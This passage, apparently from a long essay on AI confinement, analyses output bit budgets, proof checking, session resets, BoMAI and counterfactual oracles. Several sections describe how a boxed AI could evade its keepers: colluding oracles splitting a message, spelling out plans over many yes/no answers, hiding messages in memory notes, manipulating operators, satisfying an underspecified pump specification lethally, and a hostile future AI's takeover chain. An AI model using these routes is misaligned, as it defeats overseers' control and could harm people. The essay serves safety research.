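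If people wrote the library, only the verdict on it has to leave the box. But Claude also repaired some of the bugs it found, and those repairs are new code. Many different repairs would pass the same check for crashes, so an untrusted AI could choose a harmful one.

### Physics problems with a single final answer

Some problems have a short final answer that a program can check only if somebody has already worked it out. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for under $3 each on average.

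Many of the answers were originally formulas. The same formula can be written in many equivalent ways, so Chandra and colleagues specified values for the quantities in it and asked for a number instead. For example, one problem is to calculate how fast axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The original answer is a formula that covers many materials and masses, which the test replaces with two numbers, for two masses in one material.

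This is a form of normalisation, and it leaves the AI little discretion. If the keepers know the sign and the power of ten, a number with three significant digits can take 900 values, so it carries just under 10 bits. But the keepers don't get the formula, so they have to ask again for every new mass.

The test's grading program compared each number with an expert's answer, which keepers with a new problem wouldn't have. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, but these turned out to be right once the experts had corrected subtle errors in the human solutions. A gatekeeper using the original answers would have blocked correct results. Such mistakes may be common, since Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, also found broken evaluations when experts regraded physics benchmarks.

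Keepers who don't already know the answer to a problem can sometimes check the AI's answer directly, for instance by substituting a proposed solution into the original equation. They can also give the problem to several AIs and compare the results, though similar AIs may make the same mistake or tell the same lie. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, cautions that matching numbers don't show that the argument behind them is valid.

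Chandra and colleagues also ran the test without internet access, the closest any of these results comes to confinement. Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems, so an air gap might only slightly reduce its performance on work like this. Each model took the test only once, so part of the difference may be chance. Astra wrongly declared two of the problems it missed to be impossible. Keepers who didn't know the answer couldn't have told whether that claim was an error, a deception or correct.

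### Answers that need an experiment

The only reliable way to check some answers is to try them. For example, if a laboratory asks an AI for a protein that binds to a certain virus, the laboratory has to make the protein and measure whether it binds.

The AI can be useful even if most of its designs fail, as long as tests are cheap. If each design independently has a one-in-five chance of binding, a laboratory that tests ten has an 89% chance of finding at least one that binds (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89).

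Confinement is difficult here because the designs have to leave the box before anyone can test them. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so a design 100 amino acids long can carry up to 432 bits. Ten designs can carry over 4,300 bits, and the laboratory has to make all ten proteins to find out which ones work. A binding test doesn't show what else a protein does, so an AI that wanted to do harm could design one that binds to the target and is also toxic.

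Restricting the AI to choosing ten proteins from a vetted list of 1,024 would reduce its output to about 78 bits, but the keepers could no longer get new protein designs from it.

### Work that only people can judge

Experts have to check a research proof written in prose, as OpenAI acknowledged when it published its attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The October manuscripts that lack Lean proofs also need expert checking. According to Infobae, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the release to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

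Poor writing can also make experts stop reading before they reach the mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI rubbish, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A reader who did that could throw away a correct proof that a proof-checking program would have accepted, however badly it was written.

Sometimes experts can't judge an answer at all. A colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, couldn't understand a manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Translating such a proof into Lean lets a program check it instead. No comparable translation exists for a business plan or a history of the Roman Empire.

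### What a verdict leaves out

In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through its checker and had "full confidence" in it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

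Checking a proof is different from understanding it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University explains in TPR's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that reading a proof in a paper should give a mathematician a deep understanding of why the result is true. He trusted the computer's check of the Riemann hypothesis proof but did not yet understand the proof. Alpöge had also published a four-page explanation, but a gatekeeper for proofs would block it because it is free text.

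Normalisation makes a proof even harder to understand. Suppose a proof depends on a new kind of function, which the AI has given a helpful name and a comment explaining its purpose. The gatekeeper deletes the comment and changes the name to something like "d417". The function is still in the file, but nothing marks it as more important than the thousands of other definitions. Mathematicians could search for it using a weaker AI that they trust. With a yes-or-no proof oracle, they would have no file to search.

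The keepers also can't let the AI choose its own questions, because it could use its choice of theorems to send a message. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the October release, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when asked. If the mathematicians were right, a rule against AI-chosen questions would have excluded those results.

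It is less clear how much useful work would be lost. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and considered only seven relevant. Chandra and colleagues found that agents asked to invent physics problems focused too much on details that people might find uninteresting.

A verdict alone is most useful to people who already have an explanation or don't need one. Peter Scholze, a leading German mathematician, spent much of 2019 on the proof of one theorem and still had small doubts. A team checked the proof in Lean and made only minor corrections, though its members didn't fully understand the argument, according to Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. Scholze already had the ideas and wanted to know whether they were right. A company that uses a software library needs to know that the library won't crash, but rarely needs to know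 why.

Other results can build on a verdict too. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a single "yes" would remove that assumption from all of them. Each verdict takes only one bit, so a yes-or-no proof oracle could report on all 4,000 of OpenAI's problems in 500 bytes.

### The specification problem

A checker confirms only that an answer meets the conditions in its specification. An answer can meet all of them and still do harm if the specification leaves out something important.

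Suppose a hospital's engineers ask a confined AI for a program to control a pump. A patient needs 48 ml of a strong painkiller over 24 hours, at a steady 2 ml an hour. The engineers first require that the program never crash and never run the pump faster than 10 ml an hour. A program that never runs the pump meets both requirements but gives the patient no pain relief.

The engineers add a third rule, that the pump must deliver exactly 48 ml in 24 hours. The AI can write a program that runs the pump at 10 ml an hour for 4 hours and 48 minutes, then stops it. The AI can also supply a valid proof that the program satisfies all three rules. The patient receives a day's painkiller in less than five hours, which could be fatal.

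Another rule could require the pump to deliver 2 ml in every hour. That would prevent the overdose, but the pump could still deliver each hour's painkiller in the first 12 minutes. A nurse would immediately see what was wrong with all these programs, because nurses know things that the engineers never put into the rules. An honest AI might produce one by accident, but a hostile AI would look for the most harmful program the rules allow.

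None of these programs crashes, so the property Claude proved for the 123 libraries wouldn't rule out any of them. EconoTimes notes that the proofs don't show the libraries to be free of other bugs. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that software is much messier than mathematics, whose rules have been settled for centuries, and that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

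Anthropic's tests on logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow, suggest how much the right specification helps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known bugs. In one method, Claude Mythos 5 tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct. It found all 21 bugs when researchers gave it the source code and the rule that the code broke, but only eight when it had the code alone. A different method, in which an agent reviewed the code, found 20 with the rule and 11 without it.

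Newer models are better at working out the rule. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs by code review without being told the rule, though it may have remembered some of the older bugs from its training. But keepers who don't trust an AI can't rely on it to write the specification, because it could leave out whichever rule would stop it.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying this, but the results on logic bugs support their claim. Anthropic avoided some of the difficulty by taking its specifications from tests the libraries already had, but keepers who want something new have no such tests to start from.

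### The objection that important problems are ambiguous

Someone could object that the problems most worth giving to a very capable AI are not the checkable ones. People would want its help with questions such as how to prevent the next pandemic or how to govern AI. They disagree about what a good answer would be, so they can't write a test for it. To turn such a question into something a program can check, they would have to do much of the important thinking themselves.

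Good evidence supports part of this objection. Chandra and colleagues describe physics research as a sequence in which people construct a theory, choose the right question to ask of it and turn that question into a calculation. There is an answer to check only at this late stage. Ordinary use of AI is further evidence, since most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance, and a program can check little of that.

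But a problem can be precise and still be extremely difficult and important. Mathematicians have known exactly what the Riemann hypothesis states for more than 160 years, and no one has proved it. Specifying that a software library must not crash is far easier than proving that it won't, and a great deal of other software depends on such libraries. Factoring large numbers is another precise problem that is hard to solve.

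These examples don't show what share of useful work a program could check. Companies have a reason to publicise results that outsiders can confirm, so checkable successes probably attract more attention than good advice. Companies can also train models more easily on checkable problems, because a program can score millions of attempts. This may partly explain why models solve famous mathematical problems but seem weaker at choosing which problems to work on.

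For the models of 2026, that difference weakens the objection. Keepers who accept only checkable answers give up some work that these models seem to do less well, but keep the work in which the models can match or surpass experts. Even with a wide channel, people would still have to choose the questions. Chandra and colleagues reported, from experience they couldn't quantify, that agents weren't good at replacing a problem that proved too hard with an easier one that was just as interesting. They concluded that human experts still had to set the direction.

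Keepers can also divide an ambiguous problem into parts, some of which have checkable answers. To prepare for a pandemic, they could ask the AI which of 1,000 known drugs to test first against a new virus, or ask it to prove that a hospital's record system can't crash. They would have to decide for themselves which parts matter and how to combine the answers. They lose little by making these decisions themselves while they are better at them than the AI, but they would lose much more if the AI became better.

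## Sessions that are reset

A gatekeeper that lets out 5 bits per answer does little to restrain an AI that can spread its message over 100 answers. Keepers have three measures against plans that span many answers. Each measure leaves something in place that another removes, though people often treat the three as one.

A reset restores the AI to a saved earlier state, so it remembers nothing of past sessions and can't use them to improve its arguments. But a reset doesn't change the AI's goals. If one of its goals is for people to release it next year, it can still choose today's answer to make that more likely.

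Episodic reward instead removes the AI's motive to give a worse answer now to improve its position later, because nothing that happens after the current episode counts towards its reward. *An AI-in-a-box success model*, a forum post, predicts that an oracle rewarded this way won't attempt long-range persuasion. The AI may still remember earlier episodes, though, and use what it learned about its readers to earn more reward in the current one. A short horizon can also be dangerous, since a very capable AI that only wanted as much money as possible by midnight could do a lot of damage in that time.

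Destroying the instance means deleting the running copy of the AI once it has answered. That copy can't act later, even if somebody decides to release it. But the keepers will usually start another copy for the next question, and an AI that cares about its copies, or about the world in general, can still get what it wants after it's deleted.

### Two halves of a message

Armstrong and O'Rourke show how harmless answers can combine into a dangerous one. Suppose the keepers are confident that no 5-bit message can do harm, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit reply. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle can send only 32 messages, but together they can send 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, and the keepers haven't checked whether those pairs are safe.

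Suppose the keepers want to know which of 1,024 sites to drill, numbered from 0. The right answer is site 300, but naming site 700 would somehow lead to the oracles' release. Honest oracles would send 9 and 12 (300 = 9 × 32 + 12), while colluding ones would send 21 and 28 (700 = 21 × 32 + 28). If the keepers can't judge either half until they have both, each oracle may gain more from release than from honesty. If the oracles reason alike, they might not need to communicate to collude.

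Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule is to settle each answer before asking the next question. The keepers run one oracle, verify its half, reward it and terminate it before starting the other. An oracle that sent 21 would lose its reward, and any release would come too late for it to benefit. The other oracle could still send 28, which the keepers would combine with 9 to get site 316, so they must be confident that none of the 32 sites that begin with the correct half is dangerous.

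The rule works only for questions that can be split into parts that people can check separately. A combination lock that clicks after each correct digit lets people check the digits one at a time. Many useful questions are more like a lock that opens only for the whole combination.

The AI's readers also still remember both halves after the AI is reset. A hundred 5-bit answers use 500 bits of a bit budget, however often the AI is reset. The verification rule can allow more than a strict budget would, but only because it relies on the AI not caring what happens after its reward.

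### Steering people with yes and no

In theory, even a yes-or-no oracle could steer events over many questions. The argument goes like this:

1. The oracle answers truthfully until people trust it.
2. It works out a procedure that would achieve its goal if people carried it out.
3. Any finite procedure can be written as a string of 0s and 1s.
4. The oracle sends the string one answer at a time, and the people who trust it carry out the procedure.

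The third step is true, but it helps the oracle only a little. An instruction of 125 characters takes 1,000 answers, or 50 days at 20 questions a day, and people have to ask questions whose answers spell it out. Hardly anyone would ask "Is the next bit 1?" by accident, but somebody who wanted a program or a plan from the oracle might ask it deliberately, just as keepers could extract a proof digit by digit.

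The oracle could also influence people without spelling out a message. If they ask it yes-or-no questions, such as whether to hire a supplier, open an office or cancel a project, and do what it says, ten answers let it choose among up to 1,024 courses of action. This seems a more realistic danger. But the oracle can choose only among the courses its questioners offer, and it has to lie and risk discovery whenever the true answer would lead to a course it doesn't want.

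The argument also depends on the oracle having a reason to look beyond the current question. An oracle rewarded for its total number of correct answers has one, because it could steer people towards giving it more computing power or asking easier questions. Episodic reward removes this motive. A reset makes the plan harder to carry out, because the oracle no longer knows how much of the string it has sent unless the keepers include its earlier answers in the next question.

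### An operator in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a complete design based on episodic reward. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a disconnected computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0. If the operator stays, the episode ends at a time limit.

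BoMAI chooses its text only to maximize its reward in the current episode. The text can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the agent has all the reward it can get for that episode, so it would gain no reward from taking over the world. BoMAI isn't reset between episodes. It remembers every past episode and learns from it.

For this to work, BoMAI also has to believe that outside events can't change its reward. It might suspect that its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator types. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the stored number. BoMAI can't learn from experience which view is right, because both predict the same rewards as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

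Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour hypotheses that use less memory during an episode. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts what the operator will type and what reward will follow. Its starting weight is multiplied by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each additional cell of memory it uses during an episode. If β is 0.1, a program that needs 20 more cells than another starts with 10^20 times less weight, other things being equal. A program that makes the current reward depend on later events outside has to compute those events during the episode, which should take more memory than treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

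### A guarantee in the limit

Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on anything the agent's actions in that episode cause outside the room. They prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign hypotheses approaches 1. A strict enough penalty can therefore raise that probability to any level short of certainty, such as 99%.

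A second result is that, in the limit, BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor would. The mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from watching.

The results depend on these assumptions:

- The true description of the world and the mentor's true way of acting are among the hypotheses BoMAI considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one.
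- The room lets no information out while the door is closed, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

The assumption about memory is the least familiar. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence for it in ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the better-than-average entries on a public leaderboard. Tasks with more variables generally had wider networks, from 8 units for a task with 3 variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But two versions of a walking task both had 24 variables, and the harder one had a network four times as wide, so difficulty may explain part of the pattern. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say a better test would compare a task with a larger one that contains it.

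The theorem allows any finite number of dangerous episodes before BoMAI becomes safe, and one could be enough for a disaster. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the world to make elaborate plans, but they can't prove this. A stricter penalty can increase safety, but it also lowers the starting weight of the true hypothesis, so the agent may need longer to learn. Nobody can build BoMAI as defined, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over.

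### Pleasing the operator

Cohen posted an early version of the design online as *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019) and paid prizes of $20 to $120 for the best comments. One prize went to Paul Christiano, who objected that the agent would give answers that look good to a person but may not be good.

Wei Dai gave an example in which the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the answer is "yes", the operator will leave and BoMAI will earn nothing for the rest of the episode. In an episode of ten steps, a truthful "yes" might earn 1 point and a false "no" as many as 10. Dai later suggested giving a single reward for the whole episode, which would remove the reason to keep the operator in the room. Cohen accepted the broader limit that BoMAI can only do tasks the operator can grade without leaving. Developing a new drug that needs a year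 of trials doesn't qualify, but writing a persuasive proposal for one does.

Cohen's answer was to use the agent repeatedly. A cancer researcher could ask for a proposal, test it, and then be better able to judge the next one. Cohen and colleagues later sketched a version that rewards the agent for improving the operator's forecasts. At the end of the episode, the operator estimates the probability of some event, and the agent scores higher the more probability the operator assigned to the outcome that occurs. Persuading the operator of a falsehood would usually lower the score, but only on questions whose outcomes eventually become known.

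Dai's more serious worry was that the easiest way to get the maximum reward might be to manipulate the operator. For instance, BoMAI could persuade the operator of a world view that justified giving it high rewards, and the operator might later spread that view outside. Cohen replied that the agent would have no reason to spread its ideas, so any catastrophe would be accidental. He suggested having a second person watch the operator and end the episode at the first sign of trouble. If that failed without catastrophe, he said, people could improve the set-up and try again. Dai thought that blocking one kind of manipulation after another would give the agent more chances to find a catastrophic one.

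I find no resolution to that exchange in the theorem, which covers the agent's motives but not the side effects of its text.

Erasing BoMAI's memory would stop it from learning over many episodes how to influence its operators, but the proof that it matches its mentor depends on that memory.

### Language models and their memories

Today's language models are only partly reset between sessions. A model normally starts each conversation with the same weights and no memory of earlier ones. But chatbots such as ChatGPT can save facts about a user and add them to later conversations, and coding agents write notes to files that they read the next time. Such a note is a channel from one session to the next. With the vocabulary that Rinberg and colleagues used, a 500-token note can carry up to about 8,300 bits, and a person who reads it may not notice a message hidden in the choice of words.

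A reset has to cover everything an earlier session could have written to, including files, logs and code. An AI can learn about the people running it even from clues that look harmless, as an agent did in a sandbox run by AISI. Earlier sessions can also influence later ones through training, though more slowly. If a company trains its next model on conversations with the current one, text from today's sessions affects the weights that later sessions start from.

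Episodic reward fits language models less well. Training often rewards a model for one task at a time, but that doesn't guarantee that its goals are limited to the current task. BoMAI's goal is limited to the current episode by definition, whereas a language model's goals are whatever training happened to produce. Destroying an instance also achieves little when the same weights are running in many other conversations.

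Chatbot users also do not sit in a sealed room. When people act on a chatbot's advice and report back, as some of the users Sharma and colleagues studied seemed to do, the model can affect the outside world and learn the result within one session. BoMAI's safety argument depends on preventing this.

### The cost of starting again

Resetting the AI between sessions doesn't hinder a job that fits into one session. GPT-6 Astra needed only the statement of each problem for the physics calculations described earlier. Models can now finish many programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Keepers can allow such work by making sessions longer, but longer sessions also give the AI more time to act on what it learns about its keepers. In BoMAI's case, the operator would have to stay in the room for the whole session.

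Resetting an AI's memory becomes a disadvantage when work runs over several sessions. An AI tutor that is reset every evening can't detect that a pupil has made the same mistake three weeks in a row. A programming agent may retry an approach that failed the day before, unless somebody has written down that it failed.

A software project might take 40 sessions, with the AI needing 200,000 tokens of code and documents at the start and each session adding 5,000 tokens that later sessions need. An AI that kept its memory would take in 395,000 tokens by the start of the last session. One that starts afresh each time has to read 11.9 million, about 30 times as many, which costs about $60 at an example price of $5 per million tokens. The keepers can cut the reading to 4.1 million tokens, or about $20, by saving the AI's state just after it has read the original documents and restoring that state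 for each session.

The larger burden is the time people spend vetting the handovers. The 5,000 new tokens in each handover are about 3,700 words, which take 18 minutes to read at 200 words a minute. Vetting all 39 handovers takes about 12 hours, and longer if they contain code that somebody has to test. The keepers could save most of that time by letting the AI write its own notes and passing them on unread, but the AI could then send any message to its later sessions.

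## Delayed answers and answers rewarded only when unread

Keepers can delay an AI's answer to give themselves time to shut the AI down before anyone reads it. A few seconds are enough, so the delay matters little even if the answer is urgent. If the AI cares only about its reward in the current episode, it has no reason to persuade its readers to release it, because the episode ends before they start reading. But unless a program can check the answer at once, the AI has no reason to answer correctly either. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this arrangement safe but useless.

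A much longer delay serves a different purpose, which is to compare the answer with events. Suppose an AI forecasts the price of wheat on 1 June and its forecast stays sealed until then. The AI can earn a reward for accuracy, and the forecast can't move the price. By 1 June, however, the keepers can look the price up, so all they learn from the forecast is how well the AI forecasts. (Either delay, if its length is fixed, also stops the AI from using timing as a message.)

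Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle combines the two. It uses the short delay in most runs and the long one in a random few.

### How the counterfactual oracle works

A run has four steps:

1. The keepers ask about a quantity F that a program can measure later, such as a share price in three months. The oracle answers with a number, o.
2. A random draw that the oracle can't influence decides whether to hide the answer. The chance might be 1%.
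3. If the draw doesn't hide the answer, the keepers switch the oracle off with a reward of 0 and then read o.
4. If the draw hides the answer, no person ever reads it. A program waits for the true value of F, scores o against it and gives the oracle its reward, which ends the episode.

The oracle answers before the draw, so it can't write one answer for people and another for the scoring program.

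To see which answer is best, let H be the event that the draw hides the answer, and let the score be minus the squared error. With E for the average, as before, the oracle's expected reward is

−P(H) × E[(F − o)² | H].

Now let m = E[F | H], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The average squared error splits into two parts:

E[(F − o)² | H] = E[(F − m)² | H] + (m − o)².

The term with F measures how unpredictable F is, and the oracle can't change it because nobody reads o when H happens. The other term is zero if o = m and positive otherwise, so the best answer is m. If a share price is equally likely to be 10 or 20, for example, the answer 15 has an average squared error of 25, while the answer 10 has one of 50. P(H) multiplies the whole reward, so making hidden runs rarer doesn't change the best answer. The same result holds for any proper scoring rule, a formula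 that gives a forecaster the highest average score for reporting the true expected value.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains why this should be safe. The oracle has a reason to influence the world only when nobody reads its answer. If people do read it, the reward is 0 whatever they do, so a message that persuades them to release the oracle earns nothing. The argument assumes that the oracle's text can't fool the scoring program. Unlike a low-bandwidth oracle, this one can give answers of any length, so its safety depends entirely on its motives.

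### Forecasting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If people did read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 0.7 times that amount plus 0.6 times the forecast. The network learned only from runs in which nobody read the forecast.

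The network's error fell to zero on unread runs but not on read ones. For company 20, a fully trained network forecasts 6, the profit the company makes when nobody reads the forecast. When people do read it, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Across all 26 companies, the average squared error on read runs would settle at about 19.

A public forecast p comes true only if it equals the profit it leads to. If u is the unread profit,

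p = 0.7u + 0.6p, so 0.4p = 0.7u and p = 1.75u.

For company 20, the forecast that comes true once published is 10.5. If the keepers publish a corrected forecast of 7.8, the profit rises to 8.88. Further corrections give 9.53, then 9.92, and slowly approach 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is deliberately not designed for this kind of accuracy, because an oracle that searched for such forecasts would have to work out how each one changes the world.

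### Questions that survive, and the cost of hidden runs

A question suits this design if a program can score the answer and people's knowing the answer barely affects the outcome. (For an answer list, the weaker top-answer-preserving condition was enough.) The temperature in Paris at noon on 1 July meets both conditions, so a counterfactual oracle has a reason to forecast it honestly months ahead. "Will this treatment work?" is harder, because it gets a useful answer only if somebody gives patients the treatment and records the results whenever the draw hides the answer.

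If the draw hides 1% of answers, 100 runs yield one scored answer on average, with a 37% chance of yielding none. A network that needed 5,000 scored answers to learn its task would need about half a million runs. The keepers can speed this up by asking several questions in one run and adding up the scores. With 50 questions per run, 100 runs yield an average of 50 scored answers, but the keepers lose 50 answers each time a run is hidden.

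Operators also can't ask again after losing an answer. If they would put the same question to a second oracle, the first can foresee this, and its best answer is then a forecast for a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. For company 20, that forecast would be about 7.8 instead of 6. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes predict that operators will want all their answers and will reword and re-ask any question whose answer was lost, which would have the same effect.

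A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post introducing the two designs, suggested letting the oracle assume that all its future answers would also go unread. The keepers could then ask as often as they liked. Armstrong replied that the oracle would be forecasting an extremely unlikely world full of frustrated keepers. If each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden, three in a row will be hidden only once in a million tries. He preferred to hide answers less often, though that leaves fewer scored answers to learn from.

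*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle that needs no hidden runs. It chooses an answer by planning in a model of the world where answers sometimes go unread, although in reality people read every one. However, its forecasts are only as good as the model.

### Uses proposed in the contest

Armstrong's example in *Contest* was choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The keepers promise that, if the draw hides the answer, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others. They can almost always read the answer immediately and fund that team. But if the oracle gets a score only when its team is one of the two, it gets one in every 500,000 hidden runs on average. An ideal reward maximiser would still answer well, but no one could train a network on so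 few scores.

Another entry asked the oracle to predict the best posts to appear on an AI safety forum over some future period. If the draw hid the prediction, a language model would measure how closely the prediction resembled the posts that readers rated highest. The entrant saw that the oracle might write text designed to fool that model, and was prepared to use a simpler measure instead.

An entrant called evhub wanted the oracle to help people answer hard questions in stages. In hidden runs, a person would answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and a program would compare the person's answer with the oracle's. A commenter worried that the oracle might give help that made the person's final answer easier to predict. Others doubted that it would, as long as it was optimizing only its score on each question separately.

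Hidden runs can also make low-bandwidth oracles cheaper. In a contest entry, sandfort proposed comparing the oracle's choice with a random one only in hidden runs, so that the keepers would rarely have to pay for a second project. They could put a series of questions to a series of oracles and stop at the first hidden answer. With 20 oracles and a 1% chance that each answer is hidden, they would receive all 20 answers 82% of the time. Sandfort acknowledged that this makes the oracles no safer.

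Armstrong announced the winners in 2020. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* reports that the best uses of a counterfactual oracle automated or sped up difficult human work, by having the oracle report what people would have achieved by doing the work themselves. Wei Dai won the $350 prize for ideas of this kind. Such uses could save years of research, but an oracle that accurately predicts human work can't produce anything that people wouldn't have produced within the period it predicts.

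### A forecast for a world without the forecast

People who ask a question know they will probably read the answer. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) therefore objects that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world" whenever the outcome depends on what the questioner comes to believe.

For warnings, though, the oracle should predict what would happen without its answer. Suppose an oracle puts the chance that a river will flood a town at 80%, and the townspeople build barriers and stay dry. They needed to know what would happen if they did nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point about risks in general, where people want forecasts that lead them to prevent the predicted harm.

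Heitzig's objection is much stronger when the keepers can't prevent the reaction and need to plan for it. A company deciding how much to produce needs to know what its customers will do after the forecast comes out. If the oracle forecasts sales of 6 million units, the company makes that many, and the forecast raises demand to 7.8 million, the company runs out of stock.

### Several oracles

Hiding one oracle's answer doesn't help much if people can still read another's. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own forecast, but still accounts for people reading the other one.

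The fictional companies show how far this can undo the design. If one oracle forecasts 6 for company 20, the other should forecast 7.8, since people will probably read the 6 and react to it. The first should then raise its forecast to 8.88. If each oracle's answer is independently hidden 1% of the time, both have reason to keep their forecasts only when each forecasts about 10.4. That is almost the same as the self-consistent forecast of 10.5, which the design was supposed to keep the oracle from looking for.

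A single draw that hid every oracle's answer at once would solve this, but all operators whose forecasts affect one another would have to take part. Rubi and Johannes consider a more thorough remedy, having the oracle forecast a world where oracles can't exist. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to do that, because the outcome it forecasts never occurs in the real world. Such forecasts would also be poor guides to questions about AI policy. A commenter proposed the less drastic change of having the oracle forecast a world where oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions.

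### Messages from a dangerous future AI

The contest entrant cousin_it suggested asking an oracle for the message people would most want to send back from a week in the future. The same entrant found the most serious flaw in the idea, which is that an oracle without harmful goals can still pass on a harmful message by predicting it accurately.

Suppose people consult such an oracle every day, and a hostile AI would take power on day 28. On day 22, the oracle has to predict the message somebody will write on day 29 if its answer goes unread. By then the hostile AI is in control, so an accurate oracle reports what that AI would write. If the message persuades people to build the AI at once, the AI takes power on day 23.

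The process can then repeat. On day 17, the oracle predicts the message of day 24. Even if that prediction goes unread, people will probably still read the one from day 22 and build the AI on day 23, so the message of day 24 also comes from the hostile AI. Each repetition makes the takeover happen five days earlier. Cousin_it thought that messages could travel back decades in this way and concluded that people shouldn't use counterfactual oracles with long answers.

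In the discussion of *Contest*, Dai replied that the hostile AI would need a reason to write the message. It has already won in the world where nobody read the prediction, and the message benefits only a version of it in a world where somebody did. It would have to sacrifice something for a world it can never reach, like the winner in Dai's puzzle about a digit of pi. Dai also found the conclusion too absolute, because using oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances.

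Commenters found that people could break the chain by not using oracles for seven days whenever the draw hides a seven-day prediction. Nobody then consults an oracle on day 22 in the world that the day-17 oracle has to predict, so the hostile AI doesn't arrive early. An insurance fund could compensate customers who lose a week of forecasts. The pause doesn't stop a single jump, such as the one from day 29 to day 22. Cousin_it received $150 for identifying the flaw, the largest prize for an entry that didn't win.

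### What training teaches the oracle to want

The derivation shows what an oracle would do if it cared only about its reward in the current episode. A commenter on *Oracle paper* asked whether this just assumed that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong answered that the keepers give the oracle its goal, so in theory they can define that goal to cover a single episode and train the oracle accordingly.

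Rubi and Johannes point out that neural networks with different goals can behave identically in training. One network's goal might be to make only its current forecast accurate, while another's is to maximise total accuracy over all its future forecasts. If answers in training never affect which questions come later, both networks give the same answers and training can't favour either. Once deployed, the second might skew a forecast so that people ask it easier questions. Rubi and Johannes think the narrower goal is somewhat more likely to emerge, but know of no way to guarantee it or test for it.

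Training on old records would be much easier than waiting for hidden runs, but it makes the oracle's behaviour less certain. The oracle's answers had no effect on past events, so a network trained on the records could learn to forecast either what would happen without its answer or what would happen with it. Hidden runs leave less doubt about which it learns, because their scores come from the present world, where people usually do read forecasts.

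These methods can't correct an oracle that has some other goal and cares little about its score. If 1% of answers are hidden, its message has a 99% chance of reaching a reader. The keepers could reduce the danger by also restricting the oracle to a short list of answers, as sandfort's version does.

An oracle with the right goal might still be unsafe if it reasons about others like itself. Another commenter on *Oracle paper* described an oracle that treats its own answer as evidence of what similar oracles have done. It would reason that if it writes a message that would get it released, similar oracles have probably written one already, and one of them might free it in the moments before its keepers switch it off.

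### Scoring forecasts that people read

Hidden runs are expensive, so it would help if keepers could train an oracle on public forecasts instead. But publishing a forecast can make it false. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made accurate economic forecasts generally impossible, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can stay accurate after publication. Machine-learning researchers now call the subject performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a repeating process in which people fit a model, release it and find that its release has changed the data.

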